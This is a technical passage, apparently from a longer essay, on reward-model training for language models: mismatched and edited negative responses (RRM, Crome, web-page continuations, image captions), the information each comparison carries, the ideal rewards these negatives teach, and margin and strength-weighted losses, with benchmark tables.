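$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(g) + \ln\sigma(-g)\big],$$

which is lowest at a gap of zero, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at a gap of 3. Training therefore pulls all the mismatched responses under one prompt towards a common floor.

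That floor is the developer's assumption, since no annotator has compared the responses. Someone shown two rice recipes under the Moon question might well prefer the better-written one. Liu and colleagues point to a more serious case, in which one of two mismatched responses is dangerous and the other harmless. Treating them as a tie teaches the reward model that the danger doesn't matter. The rule that fitting responses win can do worse, because when a prompt asks for help with something harmful and the annotators rejected the answer that complied, the rule ranks that answer above a harmless recipe. Liu and colleagues suggest using a safety model to remove such examples.

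### Filtering out the easy examples

Each original pair yields 14 new examples, and Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy for a model to learn anything from. They trained an ordinary reward model on the 700,000 original pairs, then used it to score a random half of the new examples. They kept an example only if the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with a win labeled 1 and a tie 0.5.

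The filter therefore keeps a comparison between a fitting and a mismatched response if the model gives the fitting response at most an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 or less. It keeps a tie if the model's rewards for the two responses differ by at least 0.85. The distance between the predicted probability and the label also equals the steepness of the loss, so the filter keeps the examples that would change the model most.

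About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million scored examples passed the filter, and together with the original pairs they made a training set of 2.4 million. The filter ran only once, so training could still widen the reward gap for examples that had passed.

### What RRM improved

Both the ordinary reward model and RRM started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The first test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

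| RewardBench category | Ordinary model (%) | RRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The rise in Chat Hard is large, but many of the rejected responses in that category answer a similar but different instruction, so they resemble the mismatched responses in RRM's training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that Reasoning fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible cause is dilution, since pairs from a reasoning dataset made up about a fifth of the original data but only about 6% of the final training set.

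Reasoning does not always fall. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) retrained RRM on a smaller general dataset, using three language models and two types of reward model. Reasoning rose in five of the six comparisons and fell only with a two-billion-parameter reward model that scored each response separately.

Liu and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. They used prompts from AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's. With 64 samples, RRM's picks beat GPT-4's responses 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the ordinary model's picks. After a statistical correction for length, the rates were 62.8% and 40.5%. RRM's picks averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model's. The preference for length therefore weakened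 among responses that fit the prompt, which the labels alone could not guarantee.

Much of this benefit may come from correcting for length alone. Language models trained with DPO using the ordinary reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 33.5%, compared with 52.5% using RRM and 48.3% using ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality. Removing the ties from RRM's training data made little difference, lowering the win rate to 51.7% while slightly raising the score on a second benchmark.

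A test with an inserted phrase shows that RRM also reduces a bias unrelated to length. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and retrained both RRM and the ordinary model. It then added the same phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled responses and applied best-of-N selection. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The filter probably helped, because a first model that has learned to reward the phrase will make its largest errors on mismatched responses that contain it.

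All these results concern the order of responses. RRM outputs preference probabilities rather than separate rewards. RewardBench counts correct orderings, best-of-N selection uses only the top-ranked response, and the DPO training used the best and worst of five responses. Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions that reward each response separately, and the nine-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average rose from 79.1% to 83.5%, but that score still measures only order. None of these experiments shows that a reward gap of 7 is better than a gap of 2.

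### Crome: edited responses as negatives

Srivastava and colleagues consider a mismatched loser a coarse training signal because it teaches relevance without separating the other qualities of a good answer. Their method, Crome, replaces it with a strong negative. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It then rewrites the chosen response to be worse in one of them, or the rejected response to be better in one, while changing as little else as possible. An inaccurate edit of A might keep its first sentence but then wrongly give the Earth's shadow as the cause.

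Crome uses mismatched responses only in pairs labeled as ties. It takes two answers to the same question, edited or original, and places them under an unrelated question. After the same 0.2 filter, the training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original set of 60,000 pairs.

With the nine-billion-parameter model, Crome averaged 87.8% on RewardBench as a pairwise reward model, compared with 82.5% for RRM. For reward models that score each response separately, the averages were 85.5% and 83.5%. Most of the gain was in Safety and Reasoning, and RRM still scored higher on Chat Hard in three of the six comparisons. Crome's pairwise lead over RRM fell from 5.3 percentage points to 2.6 when Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller open model, replaced Gemini as the rewriter.

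Ties helped Crome more than RRM. Every version of Crome with ties did better than one trained on the edits alone, and ties under unrelated questions gave the highest RewardBench average. Ties probably helped RRM less because its mismatched losers already balance the artifacts, whereas in Crome only the ties do.

Crome never compares A with D under the Moon question, which leaves its treatment of weak negatives incomplete. The ties make D equal to other rice answers, but nothing in the added data ranks any of them below A. A developer who cares about D's reward needs at least some comparisons in which D is the rejected response.

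### How much one comparison teaches

Statisticians can measure what a comparison adds to an estimate. Suppose the reward is a weight multiplied by one feature of the response, such as how well it fits the prompt, and that two responses differ by $d$ in that feature. The Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression, and one comparison contributes this much Fisher information about the weight:

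$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

Here $p$ is the win rate of the negative. The variance of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the total information, so four times the information halves the standard error. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a nearly certain outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

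The factor $d^2$ has the opposite effect, since responses that hardly differ in a feature provide little information about its weight. If the true weight is 1, the difference $d$ equals the reward gap, and the information is as follows.

| Win rate of the negative | Gap | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.210 | 0.151 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.435 |
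| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.209 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.048 |

The most informative negative wins about one comparison in twelve. A negative that wins one time in ten provides about nine times as much information as one that wins one time in a thousand, and over forty times as much as one that wins 45% of the time. So moderately easy comparisons are the best value when labels cost money.

Real rewards depend on many features, which changes the case for weak negatives. A and C both address the Moon question, so they hardly differ in how well they fit the prompt, and $d$ is close to zero for that feature. We would learn almost nothing about that feature's weight from even a million comparisons like A against C. A against D is a poor comparison according to the table, but it provides some of the missing information.

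Conversely, learning to recognise whether a response fits its prompt does little to help rank plausible answers. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder trained to recover the prompt from the response. Its output distinguished chosen responses from rewritten versions with up to 87.7% accuracy, but distinguished chosen from rejected responses with only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

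The formula also assumes that an annotator chooses the better response. When a rule is used to label A as better than D, the label adds only the developer's assumption, and repeating it adds no evidence about people's preferences. The relevant quantity is then how much the example changes the model, which RRM's filter measures.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of selecting pairs for annotation, using existing reward models in place of annotators. One rule picked the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50/50, and another picked those with the largest predicted gap. D-optimal selection gave the most accurate and stable results. This method, from classical experimental design, chooses the batch of comparisons that best determines all the weights together. It applies the information formula to the features in the reward model's last layer,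 so it tends to choose pairs that differ in varied ways and whose outcome is uncertain.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that seems to favour easier pairs. They generated responses with 30 language models, selected one pair per prompt for a language model to judge, and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the untrained starting model on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark.

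| Pairs selected | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 |
| Random | 27.8 |
| Two strong answers (MaxMinLCB) | 23.0 |
| Two strong answers (DTS) | 22.4 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairs with a wide quality gap give clearer labels than pairs of similarly strong answers. This fits the information formula better than it first appears, because two strong answers are near the coin-flip end of the scale, where responses differ too little for a model to learn much. The wide gaps were between responses that both addressed the prompt, so those pairs are more like A against C than A against D. DeltaQwen's poor result is a warning against adding one kind of easy negative in bulk. Its pairs differed reliably in quality but always came from the same two models, and the team blames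 the lack of variety.

Neither study included mismatched responses among its candidates. Their results support paying annotators for moderately easy and varied comparisons, and using a rule to label mismatched responses.

### A procedure for adding them

1. **Source.** Shuffle the responses in the dataset that the reward model will train on. Exclude partners with nearly the same prompt, and generic replies such as refusals or requests for more detail, which fit many prompts. For harmful requests, don't let a rejected response win. If random partners prove too easy, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a way to make harder ones: rewrite the prompt so that it is slightly off topic, and use a strong model's answer to the rewritten prompt as the negative. The same team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, without success.

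2. **Matching.** Use each response as a winner about as often as a loser. Pairing chosen responses only with other prompts' rejected responses would bring the length bias straight back, because the winners would again tend to be longer. Negatives from a separate source need more care. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that if a model writes the negative and a person writes the better response, the reward also learns the differences in author, length and style.

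3. **Filter.** Train a first reward model on the human data alone and keep the new examples that it gets wrong by at least 0.2 in probability. Read some of those with the largest errors, since a "mismatched" response that actually fits its new prompt will also look like a large error. Then compare the lengths again. In RRM's final data the chosen responses were on average shorter than the rejected ones, so a filter can overcorrect.

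4. **Proportion.** Added examples made up about 70% of the training data for both RRM and Crome, but that share was a by-product of the filter and is not a tested optimum. A cautious developer could start with about a fifth and raise it as long as accuracy on held-out human comparisons doesn't fall, checking mathematics and code separately. In the version of RRM with separate rewards that Srivastava and colleagues trained, accuracy on held-out pairs barely moved, from 74.60% to 74.75%, so a large share need not do harm. At the far end of the scale, a developer can train on added examples alone, with no human labels at all.

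## Training on mismatched text alone

In February 2026, Fan and colleagues trained reward models on web pages, using the wrong continuation of a text as every rejected response, and reported gains on a standard benchmark. In October 2026, five of the same researchers published a study of image captions in which a model learned almost nothing useful from mismatched captions alone. Whether a model could reject the mismatched text by its topic explains much of the disagreement.

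### Web pages as preference data

Fan and colleagues joined mathematical web pages into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens, or roughly a thousand words each. The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt, and the other 1,024 are the chosen response. The rejected responses are in-batch negatives, the continuations of the other chunks in the same training batch. For example, if a batch contains a text about the Moon and a text about cooking rice, the continuation of each is a rejected response to the other's prompt.

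For a batch of $B$ chunks with prompts $x_i$ and continuations $y_i$, the loss averages the Bradley–Terry loss over every such comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_j)\big).$$

The team also applied its penalty on large rewards. A batch of 32 chunks yields 992 comparisons without any labelling. The training budget was 11 million tokens, enough for about 7,200 chunks and 220,000 comparisons.

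Most experiments started from Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, with a new, randomly initialized linear layer. Before training, such a model scores about 26% on RewardBench 2, which is close to guessing because most of the benchmark's questions offer four responses. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Training data | Math | Safety | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
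| Mid-sentence cuts, batches of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Mid-sentence cuts, batches of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Mid-sentence cuts, batches of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Cuts only at sentence boundaries | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Each figure is the highest gain reached at any point in training, so figures in the same row can come from different points. That is why the last row's average is 0.8 even though every category in it gained more.

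Larger batches helped because each prompt had 31 wrong continuations instead of 7, for the same number of tokens. Outside mathematics, the benefit levelled off at batches of 16.

The three-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points but still reached only 36.2%. The starting model matters more, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, reached 57.0% after the same kind of training.

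### Selecting and training with these rewards

Fan and colleagues also used the rewards for best-of-N selection, with up to 32 responses per prompt from Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters. The four tasks were two in mathematics, one in following precise instructions, and one in identifying hateful statements. Accuracy generally rose with the number of responses. The smaller reward model helped the one-billion-parameter Llama little or not at all, but the larger reward model gave bigger and steadier improvements.

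For comparison, the team ran two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The Skywork models were better in most settings, but the larger web-trained model matched or beat at least one of them in several cases, both on competition mathematics and on recognising hateful statements.

The reinforcement learning results need more careful interpretation. The team used different reward models to train two Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained Llama models solved.

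| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-trained reward model | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The untrained reward model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a random linear layer. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, it produced a gain of 13.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the web-trained reward model, so most of that improvement did not come from training on web pages. Training on web pages added between 0.7 and 2.1 points in all four columns. That consistency is mildly reassuring, but each figure is the best result from five passes over the training problems.

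### Where the text is cut

The most informative result is the gap between 7.7 and 0.8 points, which came from changing only how the program cut the text.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the negatives. When their program keeps sentences whole, it packs them into blocks and discards blocks that are too short. The remaining blocks in a batch tend to come from unrelated pages, so the wrong continuations are easy to reject. When the program can cut text anywhere, it discards nothing, and several chunks in a batch may come from the same page. A wrong continuation then shares the prompt's subject, vocabulary and formatting, so the model has to determine whether it actually follows the prompt.

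Fan and colleagues call this the "likely" reason on their project page, but they did not measure it. Keeping sentences whole also made the blocks vary in length and added a marker at the end of each text, and these changes could also matter. So could the cut, because a prompt that stops in the middle of an equation could encourage the model to compare the text on either side closely. Negatives from the same page may not be very common, since many web pages are shorter than a chunk. A cleaner experiment would keep the cuts the same and vary only the share of negatives from the prompt's own page.

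### Captions of other images

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the October study, compares kinds of negatives more directly. Its reward models take an image and a caption, and the chosen response is always the caption a person wrote for the image. The rejected caption is either one written for another image (a mismatched response) or an altered copy of the right one. The simplest alteration changes one fact. For instance, in a caption about two horses, the fence next to them changes from red to blue, while the length and style stay the same.

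The team fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model with captions from other images as the only negatives. It learned to prefer the right caption 99% of the time, but scored only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences between responses about images. The untrained model, which ranks responses by the probability it assigns them, scored 56.3%. Fine-tuning on altered copies gave 58.2%.

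That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's safety and bias category can account for the entire 2.3-point lead. In that category, the model trained on other images' captions scored 22.4%, compared with 45.1% for the model trained on altered copies. The team attributes the low score to a shortcut based on length and style. Judging from the study's other published scores, the category holds about 11% of the pairs, and the two models were about level on the rest.

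A second experiment used images as the responses. The team took a prompt, changed one detail, and generated an image from each version using the same random seed. A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the labels in a benchmark of generated images 56.0% of the time. Training on images made for unrelated prompts gave 52.7%, slightly worse than always choosing the more common label. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between them isn't conclusive either.

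The evidence that one-fact edits transfer is much stronger. The study's main method freezes the vision-language model and trains only a linear layer on its internal states. Trained on captions with a single changed word, that layer scored 67.3% on Multimodal RewardBench and 70.9% on VL-RewardBench, where the untrained model scored 56.9%.

### The reward that mismatched negatives teach

We can work out which rewards minimise the loss when the rejected responses are drawn independently of the prompt. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $p(y)$ its probability across all prompts. Chosen responses come from $p(y\mid x)$ and rejected ones from $p(y)$.

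Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. Training presents $a$ as the winner with frequency $p(a\mid x)\,p(b)$, and $b$ as the winner with frequency $p(b\mid x)\,p(a)$. As with human comparisons, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds:

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b)=\ln\frac{p(a\mid x)\,p(b)}{p(b\mid x)\,p(a)}=\ln\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(a)}-\ln\frac{p(b\mid x)}{p(b)}.$$

One reward satisfies this for every pair at once:

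$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+c(x).$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much more often a response appears after this prompt than in general. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived the same ratio for a related loss, in which a model picks the true item out of a batch, and showed that the ratio does not depend on the number of negatives. This implies that the larger batches in Fan and colleagues' experiments helped the model learn from limited text but did not change the ratio it was learning. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that the related loss determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, which becomes the free constant $c(x)$ in the logarithm.

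To see how this reward affects the Moon answers, suppose that the question about phases makes up one prompt in 10,000, and that 60% of its replies are the correct answer, A, and 40% are the Earth's-shadow answer, C. The rice question is equally common, and its reply is always the rice instructions, D. About one in a million replies to the Moon question is D, by accident.

| Response | Share of replies to the Moon question | Share of all replies | Reward |
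|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.6 | 0.00006 | 9.2 |
| C (on topic but wrong) | 0.4 | 0.00004 | 9.2 |
| D (rice instructions) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

A and C tie, and D ends up 13.8 below both. C is less common than A in response to the Moon question, but it is also less common overall by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. A reward model could therefore fit this target perfectly and always score D lowest, yet fail to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

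The tie is not exact if a response also answers other questions. If C were also the standard reply to an equally common question about lunar eclipses, its reward would fall by 1.25, leaving A with the higher reward. C's reward would be lower only because of that other question, and A's would fall by the same amount if it also answered a second one.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, so the reward ranks responses by how much they raise the probability of their prompt. Few responses raise it more than a copy of the question, which is consistent with Fedorenko and colleagues' finding that a chatbot trained on random replies echoed its input.

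The size of D's gap means little here, because if D never follows the Moon question, $p(D\mid x)$ is zero and the ideal gap is infinite, as it is for a negative that never wins.

### What one-fact edits add

Suppose A is correct, C is wrong, and each altered copy swaps one for the other. If the original always counts as the better version and 90% of originals are correct, A beats C in 90% of comparisons, and the ideal reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With 60% correct, the gap is about 0.41. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* derives the formula $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of originals that are correct. The gap therefore favors A even if the source text contains many mistakes, as long as more than half of the originals are correct.

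The team also tested the danger of pairing human-written winners with machine-written losers by training a model to score human captions above a language model's. The model learned to detect whether a human had written the caption. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and when it chose among a language model's captions, it picked captions that mentioned objects not in the image more often than a random choice did.

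### Facts that depend on the prompt

The tie between A and C in the example depends on C being a misconception that appears only in reply to the question it gets wrong. This assumption often fails, because many wrong answers are correct statements in other contexts.

One page in Fan and colleagues' training data contains a problem about finding the height of a room that measures 24 by 48 feet and has a space diagonal of 56 feet. The answer is 16 feet. Suppose "16" follows this text 90% of the time and "18" follows it 1% of the time, while the two numbers are equally common overall. The ideal reward for 16 is then $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, higher than the reward for 18. This gap is large even though every negative is mismatched, because 18 is the answer to other problems. This may be why mathematics showed the largest gain, though it does not explain the smaller gains in safety.

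The blue fence is the same kind of error, since other images do contain blue fences. An ideal reward model trained only on other images' captions would learn to check the fence's colour. The trained model apparently did not, probably because a random caption almost always describes a different scene, so recognising the scene is enough to reject it. Once the model scores the right scene 7 above a wrong one, the loss on that comparison is 0.001, which leaves almost no training signal for learning about colours.

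Harder mismatched text helps with this problem. If the negatives all come from the prompt's own topic, $p(y)$ changes by the same factor for every response on that topic. $c(x)$ absorbs that factor, so the ideal rewards for on-topic responses don't change. But the model can no longer lower its loss by recognising the topic, so it has to learn the finer distinctions that were always part of the target.

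### Evidence from an older training task

A similar problem arose with BERT, a language model trained partly to judge whether a second passage followed the first in the same document or came from elsewhere. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) explains that this task mixes recognising the topic with judging coherence, and that recognising the topic is easier to learn.

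*ALBERT* (2019) replaced the wrong passages with the original two passages in reverse order, so the model couldn't use topic to identify the negatives. It then tested each version of the model on both detecting wrong passages and detecting reversed order.

| Training task | Accuracy on wrong passages (%) | Accuracy on passage order (%) | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
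| Passages from elsewhere | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Reversed passages | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

Training on passages from elsewhere taught the model nothing about order, whereas training on reversed passages, the harder negatives, taught it order and most of the easier task. Its 78.9% on the easier task was still well short of 90.5%, so a developer who uses only strong negatives should expect some mistakes on weak ones.

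### Easy comparisons that still transfer

Difficulty alone cannot explain which negatives transfer well, because some very easy ones do. The caption study varied the number of changed words while keeping the images and captions the same.

| Changed words per caption | Accuracy on its own task (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
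| 13.6 on average | 99.6 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

When every colour, number and position was wrong, the altered captions were as easy to reject as captions of other images, but the benchmark scores barely changed. These runs are not perfectly comparable with the run on other images' captions, because they trained only the linear layer, while that run changed the whole network and could damage what it had already learned. Even so, the best explanation is that a heavily altered caption still describes the right scene, so the model can reject it only by checking facts, however easy the comparison is.

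This also reconciles the two studies. Models could succeed by topic alone with both sentence-boundary cuts and captions of other images, and overall scores barely changed, rising 0.8 points in one case and falling 0.4 in the other. Mid-sentence cuts worked much better because topic was no longer enough, if Fan and colleagues are right about the cause. Improvement was also easier to see in their study because they measured it from a reward model with a random final layer, while the caption study's baseline already ranked responses by probability. Length could mislead only the caption models, since every continuation from a mid-sentence cut had the same 1,024 tokens.

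### Combining mismatched text with other data

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* kept some mismatched captions. Its recipe sets their share at 15%, though they made up only 8% of the 15,000 pairs used in many of the experiments. The study doesn't show that this share helps. The full mixture scored 0.9 points higher than single-word edits alone on Multimodal RewardBench and 3.0 points lower on VL-RewardBench, but it also contained reordered captions and captions with a borrowed ending. For generated images, adding mismatched examples to the edits raised the score from 56.0% to 56.2%. A small share therefore seems to do little harm, and it ensures that the model is trained on some responses like D.

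When the team mixed altered captions in with a language model's real ones, every reward model ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But none could reliably find the most truthful of 16 real captions, whose mistakes were not the kind that the editing program makes. The team then trained a new reward model on the language model's own captions and answers, using automatic checks to separate right from wrong. The captions it chose mentioned an absent object 5.1 percentage points less often than the language model's default captions. But it scored lower on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5% compared with 67.9% for the model it replaced.

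For text, mismatched continuations may be most practical as a first stage of training before human comparisons. Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same mixture of four public preference datasets and reported their gains on RewardBench 2. The plain language model gained 6.5 points, the version already trained on web pages gained 10.4, and Meta's instruction-trained version gained 13.1. Training on web pages is thus a useful substitute when no instruction-trained model is available, but the experiment did not combine web-page training with instruction training.

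## Choosing a loss that sets the size of the gap

The plain Bradley–Terry loss changes a reward model a great deal when it gets a comparison wrong and very little when it gets one clearly right. If the chosen response scores $g$ above the rejected one, each training step pushes the gap wider in proportion to the steepness of the loss, which is

$$\sigma(-g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

This push is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5. A model therefore soon learns almost nothing more from comparing the Moon answer A with the rice instructions D. Suppose 70% of a batch is pairs like A and D with a gap of 5, and the rest is pairs like A and C, where the Earth's-shadow answer wins one time in four and the gap is 1.1. The mismatched pairs then supply about 4% of the total push.

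The push never reaches zero, though, so the gap for a response that never wins keeps growing. C's gap stops at 1.1 because C's occasional wins push it back down. If training adjusted only a single gap for a response that never wins, starting from zero, the gap $g$ after $t$ units of training would satisfy $e^g+g-1=t$. It would reach 5 after 152 units, 7 after about 1,100 and 10 after 22,000. In a real network the gap can grow faster than this, because training on other pairs changes the same weights.

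In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at where the growth happens in reward models of one to three billion parameters. The overall size of the final layer's weights hardly changed, while the internal states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart. A wide gap for D therefore probably comes from changes in the layers before the final one, which also affect the rewards of A and C.

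### Margins

A margin loss subtracts a number $m$ from the gap before computing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big).$$

Adding a margin $m$ changes the push on a pair with gap $g$ to $\sigma(m-g)$. With a margin of 3, a pair whose gap is already 5 gets a push of 0.12, about 18 times the push from the plain loss. The margin acts as a soft minimum on the gap and sets no upper limit.

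Meta introduced this loss for reward models with Llama 2 in 2023 and set larger margins for clearer preferences. Most annotators would call A "much better" than D, so D would get the largest margin, even though the plain loss already gives it the widest gap.

The gains from margins have been small. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade HH-RLHF pairs on a four-step scale, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior", and used the grades as margins. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. The team also treats a wider spread of gaps as a sign of a better model, but a margin loss widens gaps by construction, so the spread isn't independent evidence.

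Qin and colleagues also propose an adaptive margin that needs no grades. It equals the average gap in the current batch and applies only to pairs below that average. This would work badly with mismatched responses in the data. D's gap is usually above the average, so D gets the plain loss and C gets the extra push. If the average is 4, C's gap rises from 1.1 to 4, because below that point the push from C's losses outweighs the pull from its wins. The same happens to any negative that wins less than about a third of its comparisons. As those gaps rise, the average rises too, and the difference between weak and strong negatives gradually disappears.

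Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the reward model's own ability to generate text. Their reward model judges role-playing chatbots, and its margin is

$$m=\ln P(y_c\mid x)-\ln P(y_r\mid x),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model would write that response itself. A recipe is a very improbable reply to a question about the Moon. If the model considers D $e^{20}$ times less likely than A, the margin is 20. Long responses are also less probable than short ones, so a long rejected response gets a larger margin than an equally bad short one. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley–Terry model in ranking responses, but this covers the whole method, which also adds training pairs that an earlier version of the model had labelled with confidence.

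Hong and colleagues tested a loss that widens the gap further by adding two terms to the plain loss, pushing the reward of every chosen response above zero and that of every rejected response below it. It was consistently less accurate than the plain loss, which suggests that wide gaps are not good in themselves.

They also tried a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-g)$, which stops widening the gap once it reaches $m$, like the margin in *FaceNet*. It sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from language models that had not contributed to the training data. But if a negative wins some of its comparisons but fewer than half, the average hinge loss is lowest at a gap of exactly $m$, however often the negative wins within that range. With one value of $m$ for all pairs, C and D therefore end up equally far below A.

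### Recorded preference strength

Preference strength can also determine how much a pair counts, without changing the gap that the loss aims for. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, multiply the plain loss by the recorded strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L}=-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

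This has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. If a response's wins and losses are equally strong on average, the best gap is still the log-odds. If A's wins over C were all "much better" and C's wins were all "slightly better", the best gap would grow by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with three losses. It repeated the comparison starting from a model it had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

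| Loss | Starting from the language model (%) | Starting from the rating model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where each loss is large. For a "much better" pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly, with a gap of −3, the margin loss is 6.0 and the weighted loss is 9.1. Weighting therefore concentrates training on incorrectly ranked pairs. It has little effect on a weak negative that the model already ranks correctly, since tripling the gradient at a gap of 5 raises it to only 0.02.

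These differences are less certain than they look because the team also used RewardBench to choose among training checkpoints. The average also hides opposite effects in different categories. When training started from the language model, the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher than the plain loss on Safety but 3.1 points lower on Reasoning.

A model can rank responses well without realistic gaps, as the best model in the study does. The team made it by multiplying the change in weights from the rating model to the 93.7% model by 1.52, which raised the score to 94.1%. The model's rewards on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. This is the Nemotron model whose gaps on HH-RLHF were too wide to serve as log-odds, and extrapolating the weights may be one reason.

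Strength labels can also be used without turning them into numbers. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and train the model to reproduce that order. For a group in which A's win over D is stronger than A's win over C, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{g_D}}{e^{g_D}+e^{g_C}+1}-\log\frac{e^{g_C}}{e^{g_C}+1},$$

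where $g_C$ and $g_D$ are the two gaps. The second term is the plain loss for C. The first is small only if D's gap is well above both C's gap and zero. Training therefore keeps D further below A than C is, without a number for how much further, and D's gap still has no upper limit. With only one comparison in the group, the method reduces to the plain loss.

Strength ratings should mean the same thing across all comparisons in a group. One annotator's "clearly better" may be another's "slightly better", so the team ranked comparisons by strength rating only within each annotator's judgments.

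The team tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Ranking pairs by the strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over the plain loss, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed improved the score by 3.0 points and matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is a rough measure of the win rate, so this result supports gaps that follow the log-odds, despite the problem of the response with one typo. Ranking pairs by how quickly annotators answered did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in other ratings and justifications.

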